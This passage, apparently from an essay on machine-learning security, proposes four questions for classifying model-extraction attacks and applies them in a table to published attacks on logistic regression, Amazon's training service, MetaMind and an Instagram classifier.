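The objection doesn't apply to the difference between accuracy and fidelity itself. Whether a copy repeats its target's mistakes depends on the two models and the test inputs, so a paper that omits the fidelity score leaves out information about the copy without changing it. An owner who wants to prove theft, or an attacker who wants to exploit a particular mistake, needs the copy to share the target's mistakes, whether or not anyone has measured this.

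Reporting habits also do not change what an attack obtains. If Wang and Gong had reported the accuracy of every model they retrained, their attack would still have recovered a regularisation strength. Only the scheme's rule for inferring a goal from a results table depends on reporting habits, and that rule can be replaced.

### Four questions to ask about an attack

A better way to classify an attack is to ask these questions in order:

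1. **What does it deliver?** If it delivers a value that could be checked against the owner's, such as a weight or a training setting, that value gives the category. If it delivers a working model, the next question decides.
2. **For what use?** The copy might do the target's job, predict the target's answers, or help to fool the target. The attacker's choice of queries and training is better evidence of this than the results table.
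3. **On which inputs?** These are the inputs that the attacker will meet in that use, and the test should use them.
4. **Against which baseline?** This is the result that the attacker could have had without the target. It doesn't affect the category, but it determines how much the attack took.

The success measure comes in only after the second question, to test whether the attack achieved its aim. The table applies the questions to four attacks.

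| Attack | Delivers | Use | Inputs | Baseline | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues, logistic regression | Weights | Any | All possible inputs | A model trained without the target | Parameters |
| Wang and Gong, Amazon | Regularisation strength | Cheaper training | The customer's full dataset | The software's default setting | Training hyperparameters |
| Papernot and colleagues, MetaMind | A substitute | Fooling the target | Altered digits | Altered digits made on a model that never used the target's answers | Behaviour, to fool the target |
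| Jagielski and colleagues, Instagram model | A substitute | Classifying photographs | Ordinary photographs | A model trained on public labels | Behaviour, to do its job |

The attack on logistic regression is the simplest to classify, although Tramèr and colleagues reported its success as agreement between outputs. A few suitable probabilities determine all the weights of a logistic regression, so a test of the outputs is also a test of the weights, which isn't true of their neural network. The attacker's intended use of the copy doesn't affect the category, since an attacker with the weights can do anything with the model that the owner can. The choice of baseline hardly matters either, because an independently trained model would not be expected to match the target's probabilities to within one part in a billion, as the copies did.

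Wang and Gong's attack steals the weights of a small model and calculates the regularisation strength from them. Classified by what the attack obtains, these are two thefts in separate categories. The second question explains why the table lists only the regularisation strength, since Wang and Gong had no use for the small model itself. An owner planning defences should still treat the steps separately, because protecting the weights would stop this attack before it reached the regularisation strength. Success is measured on the customer's full dataset, because that is where the stolen value has to work.

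Papernot and colleagues' substitute was much less accurate than its target, so it would count as a poor copy if classified and judged by accuracy. It still fooled the target, which was what the attackers had chosen their queries to achieve. The fourth question is hard to answer for this attack because the attackers drew the first 100 digits themselves and so knew the right labels without asking MetaMind. A suitable baseline would be a network trained on those digits, and on altered versions of them, with the attackers' own labels. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of their 78.72% success rate came from what they learned from MetaMind and how much they could have achieved alone.

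Jagielski and colleagues measured both accuracy and fidelity for their copy of the Instagram model, so classifying the attack by measure would put it in two groups. Its use puts it only in accuracy extraction, which is how they describe it. They judge the attack by whether the copy classifies photographs better than the baseline. If the attacker wanted to fool the target instead, the relevant inputs would be altered photographs.

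The 2023 survey's table of attacks lists this paper only under parameters, because one of the paper's attacks recovers weights. The substitute-training experiments appear in neither behaviour group, even though those groups rest on the paper's own distinction between accuracy and fidelity. A paper can contain several attacks, so each attack needs its own answers to the four questions.
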